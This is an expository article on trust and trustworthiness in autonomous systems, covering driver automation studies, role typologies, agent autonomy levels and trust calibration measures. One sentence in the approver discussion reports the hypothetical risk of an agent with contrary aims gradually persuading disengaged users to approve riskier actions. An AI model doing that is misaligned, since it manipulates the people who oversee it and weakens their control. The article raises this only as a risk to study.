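# Trust and Trustworthiness in Human Interaction with Autonomous Systems

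## What trust and trustworthiness mean

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that choose and carry out actions with little or no human direction at the time. They include driverless cars, care robots and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Trust is an attitude of a system's users, a willingness to depend on it when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, the degree to which it safely does what the people who depend on it need, under the conditions they meet. Psychologists, management scholars, philosophers and software engineers have studied how the two are related, and much of their work concerns cases where they do not match.

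A familiar example is the partially automated car, which keeps to the centre of its lane at a speed the driver selects and slows down for other vehicles, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes two studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, and a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one study, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with partial automation for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the automation on than with it off. One group, recruited for its heavy highway driving, was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system.

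A driver in such a car who looks down at a phone is relying on the car to steer while nobody watches the road. Trust is a state of mind that may or may not explain this reliance, and trustworthiness depends on whether the car would cope if a stationary vehicle appeared ahead. The Volvo study provides direct evidence only about reliance. Two of its three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, and IIHS suggests that these drivers grew bolder or more complacent as they got used to the system. Complacency is a kind of trust, but boldness could equally be a greater willingness to take a risk that the driver fully understands.

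### The main definitions

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) offers a definition of trust between people at work that many later writers start from. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something important to lose. Trust in this sense is a willingness to take a risk, which is distinct from actually taking it. Trust also requires more than being able to predict what someone will do. In Mayer and colleagues' example, employees don't bring bad news to a superior because they can predict that he will punish whoever delivers it.

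The other party's ability, benevolence and integrity all contribute to this willingness. Ability is skill within some domain, so a colleague may trust an analyst with the figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues call these the factors of trustworthiness, but in their model trust depends on how able, benevolent and principled the other party seems. People also differ in their general readiness to trust, which influences their trust even before they know anything about the other party.

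Lee and See applied this literature to machines in *Trust in automation* (2004). They define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, which includes both autonomous systems and simpler devices. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine.

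Lee and See define trust as an attitude rather than a willingness, drawing on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Whether trust leads to reliance also depends on the operator's workload, their confidence in their own skill, and the effort of engaging the machine. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but never find the time to switch it on. Defining trust as an intention or a behaviour would therefore risk confusing its effects with the effects of these other factors. Mayer and colleagues' willingness is closer to an intention, but the difference is small for most purposes, since both definitions require that the person has something to lose.

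Neither definition covers how good the machine is. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards organisations, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Stakeholders are the people and organisations with an interest in the system, and "verifiable" means that performance can be measured and demonstrated with objective evidence. The notes to the definition list characteristics such as accuracy, reliability, safety, security, privacy and transparency, and each sector decides which of them apply.

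This definition is demanding, because a system that works perfectly doesn't meet it unless someone can show that it works. But it is also too easy to satisfy, because it measures a system against people's expectations, which can be wrong. Measuring a system against people's needs is safer. A nursing home resident who expects little from a care robot may need much more, so the robot could meet her expectations and still fail her.

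Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues (2026), in *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, separate the two halves of the ISO/IEC definition. Their literature search identified 128 relevant works but no agreed list of characteristics; some frameworks had five and others more than 40. They find a common core of two requirements. A system must be able to do dependably what its makers intend, and stakeholders must be able to examine its behaviour and justify their confidence in it, which they call assessability.

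Software engineers also draw a more practical contrast between trust and trustworthiness. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) links trustworthiness to designing systems that behave safely and guarantee security and quality, and trust to whether people find those systems acceptable. People can easily reject an algorithm that imposes decisions on them, even if it is well engineered. Acceptability is a looser notion than willingness to be vulnerable. A bank customer may find an automated loan decision unacceptable and still have to live with it.

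### When trust and trustworthiness come apart

Máté and colleagues state that trust and trustworthiness can each occur without the other, since users may fail to trust a sound system because they cannot assess it, and may trust one that does not deserve it. The table gives an example of each combination. The ship and the paper mills come from Lee and See, and the compass and the apps come from Devitt's *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2018). Some of these machines are simpler than autonomous systems, but the same combinations apply.

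| | The system is trustworthy | The system is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| People trust it | A sailor steers by a compass that points accurately to magnetic north. | The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. |
| People do not trust it | Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the possible benefit. | People who know that an app may share their data for profit accept its privacy policy anyway. |

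Devitt's compass can move from the trustworthy column to the untrustworthy one while the sailor's trust stays the same. If iron nails near the needle pull it away from its true reading, the compass is no longer trustworthy, but the sailor keeps trusting it until she lands on the wrong shore. Users of the apps rely on them every day because the benefits are hard to resist, so anyone who took that reliance as a sign of trust would put these users in the wrong row. Lee and See infer trust or its absence from what the crew and the operators did, and that inference may not be reliable either. For example, a mill operator who fears for his job might reject a controller that he thinks is entirely capable.

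The table also simplifies, because trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees. Overtrust is trust above the level that a system's trustworthiness justifies, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust below it. They call the match between trust and trustworthiness calibration. The right level of trust can differ between functions within one machine. For example, a car may deserve a lot of trust to hold its lane on a clear motorway but very little to notice a lorry parked across the road.

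### Misuse and disuse

Overtrust and undertrust are states of mind, and the behaviors that often accompany them are called misuse and disuse. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define misuse as overreliance on automation, which can result in poor monitoring or biased decisions, and disuse as the neglect or underuse of automation. They argue that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that these often happen because designers set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is.

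A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of every 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the hours without one. Over 1,000 hours, the operator hears about eleven alarms, and about ten of them are false. Operators who learn to ignore the alarm are disusing a device that would have warned them of every fault.

Parasuraman and Riley add a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator's job then becomes a by-product of the automation, consisting of whatever tasks were not automated. Abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse. The driver of a partially automated car arguably has this kind of job, since the main remaining task is to watch a machine that seldom needs intervention.

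In public debate, "misuse" often means something closer to breaking the rules. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that a member of Congress asked the American road safety agency to act against misuse of Tesla's driver assistance systems. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, attributed a fatal crash in Philadelphia in 2024 partly to distraction arising from a driver's "overreliance on and misuse of" partial automation, as though the two were different. For Lee and See, misuse occurs when people rely on a machine inappropriately without realising that they have violated the assumptions behind it. A driver who knows the car's limits and picks up the phone anyway fits the public sense of the word better than theirs, and may not overtrust the car at all.

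### Trusting a machine or only relying on it

Some philosophers would object to the phrase "trust in a machine". On the traditional view, as Devitt describes it, reliability is necessary for trust but not sufficient. People rely on a shelf to hold their books, but it would be odd to say they trust it. Full trust seems to require a party that has attitudes toward its own actions and can apologise when it lets somebody down. An autonomous system does not care about people or wish to protect its reputation, so on this view people can rely on it but cannot fully trust it. Máté and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that a system cannot intend good or be honest in the way a person can, so benevolence and integrity do not carry over directly from people to machines.

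Psychologists can answer that people adopt the attitude anyway. Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition of trust to parties whom the trusting person *perceives* as acting with volition, so a machine qualifies if its user sees it that way. Lee and See cite evidence that people respond to technology socially. For example, dominant users tend to like software that uses phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users prefer gentler wording. This is good reason to think that people trust machines, but it doesn't settle whether they are mistaken to do so.

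Devitt goes further in her own reply, using a model from management research that divides trust into competence and integrity. She suggests that the competence may belong to the machine and the integrity to the engineers, designers and company representatives behind it. These people can report honestly to regulators on how the system works, even when an ordinary user could not follow the explanation. A user's trust would then rest on the machine's reliable operation and the organisation's honesty.

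The reply is more convincing because it includes the concession that the moral part of trust is directed at people. It is weaker for systems that keep learning after release, because they may come to act in ways their makers did not foresee. The makers' good faith then accounts for less of what the user depends on.

The dispute matters more to people who design questionnaires than to the driver with the phone, who is in the same danger whichever word is right. If an item asks whether a car is honest or means well, no fact about the car could answer it, and respondents may be describing the manufacturer or a character they have imagined. The dispute also matters to assessors. If integrity lies with the organisation, they cannot establish it by testing the machine and have to examine how the company tests, reports and advertises. The ISO/IEC vocabulary allows for this by applying "trustworthiness"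 to organisations as well as products.

### Requirements, verification and validation

Engineers approach trustworthiness through requirements, which state what a system must do, or how well it must do it, precisely enough for someone to check. "The car shall be safe" is too vague to check. ISO/IEC define safety as a property that holds "under defined conditions", and a usable requirement has to name those conditions, such as the kind of road, the speed, the weather, and what the driver is doing. Verification means checking that the system meets its requirements, by mathematical proof, simulation, testing or monitoring in use. Validation means checking that the requirements are the right ones for the people concerned.

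The second IIHS study shows why engineers need both. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. At the time, the car's Autopilot system monitored their attention only through a sensor that registered turning force on the steering wheel. Suppose the requirement was to show a reminder if the sensor detected no hands for a set time, and to escalate the warning if the driver did not respond. Engineers could verify that fairly easily. In a little more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, and they responded to a reminder in about three seconds on average. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%.

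By those figures, the reminder worked, but the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% over the same weeks. Around the alerts, drivers also looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. About half of the warnings had gone to drivers with at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers had learned from the system that, in the words of IIHS president David Harkey, "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". A reminder of this kind can pass verification and still fail validation, because safety requires a driver who watches the road. The sample was small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 Autopilot lockouts. IIHS also concedes that the effect on safety is hard to measure.

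Validation depends on whose needs count, and people relate to the same technology in different ways. Autili and colleagues distinguish three roles. A person in a proactive role takes the initiative and instructs, programs or reshapes the system, as a factory worker does when teaching a robot a movement by demonstration. A person in a reactive role responds to events or prompts from the system. The Volvo and Tesla volunteers were all in this role, since they had to supervise the car and respond to its warnings. A person in a passive role gives little or no input but is affected by what the system does, like a customer whose loan application a bank's software rejects.

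## The proactive, reactive and passive roles

A person's role affects how much of a system's behaviour they can see and what they can do when it goes wrong. A worker who teaches a robot a movement can watch the result and teach it again, while a loan applicant sees little more than the decision. Autili and colleagues give an example of each role, although the examples don't fit the roles exactly.

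The example of the proactive role is a collaborative robot, or cobot, which works close to people in a factory. Workers who understand manufacturing but not robotics can program it in a simple textual or graphical language, by voice, or by showing it a movement and correcting its mistakes. They continue to program it while working alongside it.

The example of the reactive role involves a robot in a nursing home. The robot holds short conversations to assess a resident's health, brings medication and water, and logs each interaction so that caregivers can check whether the resident took the medicine. It also checks on residents regularly and alerts the nursing staff if someone needs help. Residents and nurses are reactive when they respond to its questions and alerts.

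The example of the passive role is a bank whose AI analyses customers' transactions, offers them financial advice and helps decide who gets a loan. Customers take the initiative when they open the bank's app, but they have no part in the loan decision, which may discriminate by nationality or gender without anyone noticing.

### Where the typology comes from

Autili and colleagues take the three roles from earlier research on how people interact with systems and use them to organise a roadmap of 14 research directions for software engineers, including proposals on requirements and verification. They first drew up a list of human, societal and environmental values from academic literature, ethics guidelines and laws such as the European Union's AI Act. They then identified the challenges that these values raise, and at this stage two of the researchers took part in a workshop on the future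 of software engineering in Brazil in July 2024. Finally, they formulated the research directions and tried them out in three of their own research projects. Two concern robots that take account of people's ethical preferences, and the third concerns software that adapts a person's dealings with digital services to their ethics and privacy preferences.

They admit that the roadmap may be incomplete, that their interpretation of the material could have introduced bias, and that new laws may add to the list. They propose a future empirical study with domain experts. The last round is also a fairly weak check, because they tested their ideas in projects they had helped to shape. None of the rounds tested whether different readers would put the same person in the same role. The typology is therefore a reasoned proposal, and its value depends on whether the differences it identifies matter.

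The boundary between the proactive and reactive roles has changed at least once. In a shorter version for the same workshop, Autili's co-authors called the reactive role "active" and acknowledged that it could overlap with the proactive one. The later definition of the reactive role still includes using applications and controlling devices, which people often do without any prompt. It is clearer to call the role proactive when the person starts the exchange and reactive when the system or an event does. The passive role depends instead on how little the person contributes. The typology thus combines initiative with amount of input, and these two criteria can put the same person in different roles.

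### What each role can see and correct

The table covers one person from each example. The nurse represents the reactive role because a nurse has more power to intervene than a resident does.

| | Proactive: a worker teaching a cobot | Reactive: a nurse answering a care robot's alerts | Passive: a customer applying for a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the system to | understand what the worker meant and do it safely, including in situations the worker never showed it | notice when a resident needs help and raise the alert in time | judge the application fairly, using correct data |
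| Stands to lose | physical safety, time and materials | professional standing, while the resident may lose their health | the loan, and some privacy |
| Can observe | the cobot's movements, but not the rule it has learned | alerts and logs, but not the problems the robot missed | the decision and perhaps a reason, but not how the system treated other applicants |
| Can correct | the instruction, before and during the work | the situation, by going to the resident and taking over from the robot | nothing at the time, though the bank may allow an appeal afterwards |

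Gaps in what people can observe can mislead even a careful person. Suppose a care robot detects nine out of ten falls and never raises a false alarm. Every alert the nurse answers is genuine, so the robot seems perfect from its alerts alone. The nurse learns of a missed fall only if somebody happens to find the resident. The nurse could therefore overtrust the robot despite drawing a sensible conclusion from its alerts.

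The nurse also has more power than the resident to correct the robot. A care home that asked only its nurses whether they trusted the robot would learn little about whether the residents, who are most at risk, trust it.

Trust is harder to identify in the passive role, because willingness to depend on a system implies some choice. A customer may be able to go to another bank, but a pedestrian can't choose which cars drive past. Researchers can ask people in this role about their trust but can observe little reliance, and being near a system is not evidence of trust in it.

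More information may not help passive users much if they can't act on it. Autili and colleagues give the example of Apple's app store, which in December 2020 introduced privacy labels showing what data each app collected and why. According to a large-scale study they cite, the labels did little to discourage developers, and apps continued to collect most of the sensitive data. In April 2021 Apple began to require apps to ask permission before tracking users beyond the app. The number of apps that collected data for tracking then fell by a statistically significant amount. The labels let users observe more, while the permission request also let them correct what an app did, which moved them from a passive role to a reactive one. This was not a controlled experiment, so other changes over those months may have contributed to the fall.

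### Trusting a system to understand an instruction

Proactive users depend on the system in an additional way, because it must understand their instructions as well as carry them out. They therefore may not need the least trust, even though they decide what the system will do.

A worker might teach a cobot by guiding its arm from a tray to a box several times. The cobot could learn to close its gripper at a fixed point in space, or it could learn to find the part on the tray and grip that. Both rules reproduce the demonstration exactly and give different results only when someone moves the tray. A cobot using the first rule then closes its gripper on empty air or on a colleague's hand. The worker could not tell which rule the cobot had learned by watching it repeat the movement correctly a hundred times with the tray in its usual place.

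The mistake may also lie in the instruction. Autili and colleagues expect programs written by non-experts to contain errors, and they call for tools that help users find them. They describe one line of research in which a user writes a robot's task in a restricted form of English. Software translates it into temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about order and time, and other programs can use the formula to generate a plan or check the robot's behaviour.

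Such a check can show that the robot satisfies the formula, but not that the formula matches what the user meant. A caregiver who tells a robot to "visit rooms 3 and 4" might mean in that order or in any order, and once or throughout the night. A restricted grammar can force her to choose between these readings, so that she depends less on the robot's interpretation. Voice commands in ordinary language are easier to give, but they leave more for the robot to interpret.

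### Mixed and changing roles

Autili and colleagues acknowledge that one person can be proactive for some functions of a system, reactive for others and passive for the rest. In their nursing home example, residents are reactive when they respond to the robot's questions, but they or their helpers may also be proactive and tell it in advance what risks they will accept. The robot should also watch residents for signs of distress, and they are passive toward that function.

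Roles can also change during a single task. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, imagine a user who asks an agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. In one version of the example, the user is proactive at first, specifying which actions need approval, such as getting past a login screen. The agent then displays a plan without inviting comments and chooses which datasets to download and analyse, while the user is passive. When a tool requires an access key, the agent asks for it and the user becomes reactive. If the user has no key, the agent changes the analysis to avoid the tool. It also asks the user to confirm the format before it writes up the results.

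The user in this example has answered every question but may still not know which articles the agent skipped because it couldn't open them. The quality of the result depends largely on choices the agent made while the user was passive. Answering the agent's questions could make the user feel more in control of those choices than they were.

A driverless taxi can involve people in all three roles at once. *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary, describes several of them. A dispatcher puts the vehicle into service and, under a Chinese standard, also sets the destination if the system has not planned a route. A remote assistant responds when the vehicle needs information, for example by interpreting the gestures of someone directing traffic, but does not drive. A cyclist in the next lane gives the taxi no instructions and may not know that it has no driver.

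The dispatcher is proactive, the assistant reactive and the cyclist passive, and each is likely to see different evidence about the same taxi. The assistant mostly sees the taxi when it needs help, so may think it worse than it is. The cyclist may see only one manoeuvre. The cyclist also relies on both the taxi and the assistant's judgement, so the taxi's trustworthiness depends partly on the people who support it.

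### Classifications of machines and of people

Older classifications mostly sort machines by how much they do. In the 1970s, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Its levels range from the person doing the whole job to the computer doing it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of AI agents that organisations build for themselves, traces the levels of driving automation and recent levels for AI agents back to this scale. These scales also describe people indirectly, since the person does whatever the machine doesn't. But they concern the division of work between a machine and its operator, so they leave out anyone who only bears the consequences.

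The best-known scale for cars comes from the engineering association SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from no automation at level 0 to full automation at level 5. A level applies to the features in use, so one car can operate at several levels during a trip. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) describes how the standard first settled technical terms and only later expanded to recognise human roles.

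SAE now also classifies people, as drivers, passengers, fallback-ready users (who must take over when necessary), dispatchers and remote assistants. FAME's *User* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated transport, states that these roles do not overlap but that people may perform them in different orders during a trip. The categories are more precise than proactive, reactive and passive, at least for cars, but they cover only users of the automated vehicle and exclude other road users, such as a cyclist beside the vehicle.

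Research on robots included such people much earlier. Scholtz (2003), in *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*, observed that robotics experts had developed most ways of interacting with robots for other experts, and that more capable robots would need to suit a wider range of people. She classified people by their relation to the robot, with roles including supervisor, operator, mechanic, teammate and bystander. A bystander shares a space with the robot but has no task involving it. Scholtz and Bahrami (2003), in *Human-Robot Interaction*, described an evaluation method for the bystander role alone.

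The bystander is the closest match to the passive role, but a bystander may be able to stop a robot by stepping in front of it, a crude form of correction that the loan applicant lacks. The bystander also may never have asked for any service, whereas the applicant asked for the bank's.

Feng and colleagues name their five levels after roles for the user, which makes the scheme look like a classification of people:

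- An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can edit its output or take over at any time.
- A consultant gives advice and asks for changes while the agent leads, but may have no means of taking over directly.
- An approver responds only when the agent meets an obstacle that it can't resolve or needs permission for a consequential action.
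- An observer can read the agent's activity logs and use an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise influence its work.

The levels grade the agent's autonomy, which Feng and colleagues define as the extent to which its design lets it operate without user involvement. They treat autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from how capable the agent is. They propose measuring it by how little help the agent needs to reach a chosen level of success. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and each later round adds more user involvement until it reaches that level.

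Feng and colleagues also define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent. Someone who receives an email from the agent, or whose personal data it copies, has no role in their scheme. Autili and colleagues argue instead that everyone is a user of the systems on which a society runs. This definition is too broad for designing an approval button, but it includes people who could be harmed without ever using the product.

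The five levels add to the table of roles by showing that observation and correction can vary independently. An observer may be able to read a complete log of the agent's actions but have no way to intervene except by switching it off. A consultant can see the work in progress, pause it and ask for changes, but can't freely edit the result.

The terms for these roles can easily cause confusion because they may describe either the person or the AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, includes both the levels of Feng and colleagues, which describe the user's role, and an older scheme in which the AI is a consultant or collaborator. An AI consultant acts only when a person calls on it, whereas an agent whose user is a consultant takes the lead. Lee (2026), in *Proactive Computing*, applies "proactive" to machines that act before anyone asks them to. The more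 proactive a machine is, the less initiative it may leave to the person. For example, a home that predicts its owner's comfort and adjusts the heating itself leaves the owner in a passive role.

### The driver who mostly watches

The driver of a partially automated car is hard to place in one of the three roles. The driver is assigned the reactive role, but for much of a motorway trip has nothing to respond to and does little more than a passenger. Even the attention warnings in the IIHS study of Tesla drivers were about hands on the wheel rather than danger ahead.

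In SAE's taxonomy, a person's role is the one the system is designed for them to perform, whatever they actually do. SAE gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control who fails to monitor the road. He is still the driver, even though he is neglecting that role. This rule makes sense because if behaviour determined the role, a driver who picked up a phone would become a passive user, and we could no longer say that he had failed to monitor the car.

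Assigning roles does not by itself show how a car's design affects the driver. People who have little to do can lose track of what a machine is doing, which researchers call being out of the loop, and may then respond badly when they have to intervene. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved and reduce this problem. Even a conscientious driver could fall out of the loop in a car that steers itself well for an hour and then requires help within seconds.

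The reactive role also covers two jobs that require different kinds of trust. A fallback-ready user at SAE level 3 mainly waits for a request to take over, and so has to trust the car to detect when it reaches its limits. At level 2, which includes today's partial automation, the driver has to notice danger unprompted and can't wait for a warning as a level 3 user would, because the car may give no warning of a lorry parked across the road.

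Similarly, a user who approves an AI agent's every request without reading it has a reactive role but contributes almost nothing. Feng and colleagues describe the approver's role as "more passive" than the consultant's, and warn that disengaged users may approve actions without much care. An agent with aims contrary to its user's could exploit this by gradually persuading the user to approve riskier actions. They also point out that if an agent needs only a simple approval to carry out a risky task, it may be about as risky as one that needs no approval.

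It makes sense to classify people by their assigned role and describe their activity separately, especially when comparing studies. A laboratory volunteer who answers a prompt every few seconds and a driver who has to intervene once a month are both in a reactive role. But the volunteer gets far more practice and far more evidence of the system's mistakes, so a finding about the volunteer's trust may not apply to the driver.

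## When trust is warranted and how the gap is measured

A driver can trust a car too much in one place and too little in another, and an overall verdict of overtrust or undertrust can hide this variation. Besides calibration, Lee and See describe appropriate trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of a machine's capability. It is poor if large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular time. Trust has functional specificity if it differs between the machine's functions and modes, and temporal specificity if it follows changes in capability over time or from one setting to another.

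### Right on average, wrong everywhere

Suppose a car handles 95% of situations on clear roads but only 55% in roadworks. If three quarters of situations occur on clear roads and the rest in roadworks, it handles 85% overall (0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 55). Anna expects the car to handle 85% of situations wherever she is. Ben has noticed that it performs worse in roadworks, but he underrates it everywhere.

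| | Clear roads | Roadworks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the car handles | 95% | 55% | 85% |
| What Anna expects | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| What Ben expects | 75% | 35% | 65% |

Anna overtrusts the car by 30 points in roadworks and undertrusts it by 10 points on clear roads. Her trust is exactly right on average only because clear roads are three times as common. It has no resolution, because it stays the same in both settings while the car's performance changes. Ben undertrusts the car by 20 points in both settings, but his trust rises and falls exactly as much as the car's performance does.

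Anna lacks temporal specificity, which for Lee and See includes adjusting to a change of setting. If she assumed the car detects stationary lorries as well as it holds its lane, she would also lack functional specificity.

A questionnaire that measured only overall trust would make Anna look like the better judge. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of how learning about a model's limitations affects lay users, reports that much research still records trust as a single overall rating, even though calibration depends on how trust relates to capability. The study instead collected repeated judgments and compared them with the system's performance on each case.

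### Trust that responds to trustworthiness

Calibration measures how closely a person's trust matches a system's trustworthiness, but not why they match. Suppose Anna trusts her car because she likes its touchscreen, and the car happens to deserve that much trust. If a software update makes the steering worse but doesn't change the screen, her trust will stay the same.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call this kind of trust unwarranted. They define warranted trust as trust caused by a system's trustworthiness, which means that someone could, at least in theory, change the trust by changing the trustworthiness. In their example, a developer with a large budget tends to produce both a better interface and a better model, so a polished interface often accompanies good predictions. But the polish doesn't cause the good predictions,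 and a user who trusts a model because of its interface would still trust a worse model with the same interface.

Jacovi and colleagues define trustworthiness in relation to a contract, an explicit or implicit agreement about what the system will do. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract, so it may deserve trust under one contract and not under another. They imagine a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time overall but more often right about some groups of people than others. An explanation that reveals this pattern lets a loan officer anticipate when the model will be right, even though it doesn't improve the model's average accuracy. In Lee and See's terms, the explanation improves the officer's resolution.

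The causal definition suggests a test with three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change its real trustworthiness, for example by handicapping it, improving its predictions or replacing it with an oracle that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more people's trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) used a similar design in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*. Eighty people in a reactive role used reports from search agents that disclosed 20%, 50% or 100% of their findings. The researchers' earlier analysis had linked trust to the agents' capability, but also to how easy the agents' movements were to follow.

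The test can easily go wrong if people don't have a chance to notice the change before the second measurement, because even fully warranted trust will then seem unchanged. The test also needs a comparison group whose system stays the same, since trust may drift as people get used to a system. And the participants must have something to lose. Jacovi and colleagues examined a collection of seven language datasets used to study explanations, and judged that only two or three involved both real effort for a person and a harmful outcome if the model was wrong. If people can easily answer a question themselves and a mistake wouldn't harm them, asking whether they trust the model's answer measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

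Warranted trust can still be miscalibrated. A driver who always expects 20 points more than the car delivers, but revises that expectation whenever the car changes, would pass the test while overtrusting the car. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) adds that, conversely, appropriate trust need not be warranted. Anna's trust in her touchscreen, for example, is appropriate only by luck. It does no harm until the car changes, but manufacturers update software often, so such trust may not stay appropriate for long.

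Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust arises when users understand how the system reasons and its reasoning matches their idea of good reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust arises from the system's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Extrinsic trust is in effect trust in an evaluation, so it is warranted only to the extent that the cases evaluated resemble those the user will face. For example, a test on clear roads gives Anna little reason to trust the car in roadworks.

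### Judging a system by its cues

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, model how users form an impression of a system's trustworthiness. The model adapts psychological theories of how people judge each other's personalities. Nobody can observe extraversion directly, so people infer it from cues such as talkativeness or colourful clothes. Users cannot observe trustworthiness directly either, so they infer it from cues such as an accuracy figure in the manual, an explanation, a crash or the company's logo.

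An accurate judgment depends on four things:

- **Relevance.** The cue must have some connection with the system's trustworthiness. A humanlike manner has none, since designers can give one to any system.
- **Availability.** The user must have access to the cue. The quality of the training data would often be informative, but users rarely get to see it.
- **Detection.** The user must notice the cue. Information behind an inconspicuous link is available but easy to miss.
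- **Utilisation.** The user must interpret the cue correctly and give it the right weight. Lay people seem to give a few experiences of their own more weight than the results of large tests.

The model helps to explain different cases of misplaced trust. If a nurse hears every alert from a care robot but never learns about the falls it missed, the problem is availability. Paying closer attention to the alerts would not help her, but a monthly count of falls that staff discovered themselves might. If she had that count and ignored it, the problem would be detection or utilisation, and training might be a better remedy.

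Many cues come from other people. Schlicker and colleagues call these secondary cues and describe how they spread. A designer tests a system and publishes some figures, a certification body uses them to decide whether to issue a label, a manager sees the label and buys the system, and employees see that the manager approves. Secondary cues save a lot of work, but they can be deliberately false, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, or omit something important. People in a passive role probably depend on them most. A loan applicant can hardly test the bank's software and may have to rely mostly on the bank's reputation and what other customers say.

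An honest secondary cue can also mislead, because people apply different standards. Schlicker and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time. A novice who would do worse alone might judge it trustworthy, while an expert might require 95%. The system's performance can also differ between people with the same standard. If a patient with light skin and a patient with dark skin both want a system that recognises at least 90% of melanomas, one that recognises 95% on light skin and 80% on dark skin meets the standard only for the first patient.

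Schlicker and colleagues conclude that a system has as many levels of trustworthiness as there are people assessing it. This is reasonable when standards reflect different needs. But they also accept that a person can make the system more trustworthy by lowering their standards, so their model has the same weakness as the ISO/IEC definition, which depends on expectations rather than needs.

The cue model is a theory, and its four conditions are hard to measure. In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues applied the cue model to medical agents built on language models. They attributed differences between participants' judgments partly to the benchmarks and standards people used and to how they found and interpreted cues.

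### Subtracting one estimate from another

Since nobody can observe either trust or trustworthiness directly, any measured gap between them is a difference between two estimates. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that calculates this gap during a conversation:

Δ = H − M

H is an estimate of the user's trust and M an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1. A threshold τ sets how large the gap Δ must be to matter. If Δ is greater than τ, the system records overtrust; if it is less than −τ, it records undertrust; and anything in between counts as well calibrated. Ding and colleagues set τ at 0.08 for hiring tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.06 for legal tasks, so that smaller gaps would count where they judged the risk to be higher.

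Fifteen people tried the chatbot, five in each field. They were proactive when they wrote prompts and reactive when they accepted or rejected the answers. H started from a questionnaire, with answers from 1 to 7 rescaled to 0 to 1. After that, H depended mostly on whether participants accepted the chatbot's answers, and less on their ratings. M started at 0.925, the language model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. A hidden observer then raised or lowered M by recording good and bad events and rating their severity.

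All 15 sessions began in undertrust. The participants' starting values ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, well below 0.925. To start within the tolerance, a participant would have needed an average answer above 6 out of 7. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements produced this starting gap. A benchmark score of 0.7 and a rescaled questionnaire answer of 0.7 may not mean the same thing.

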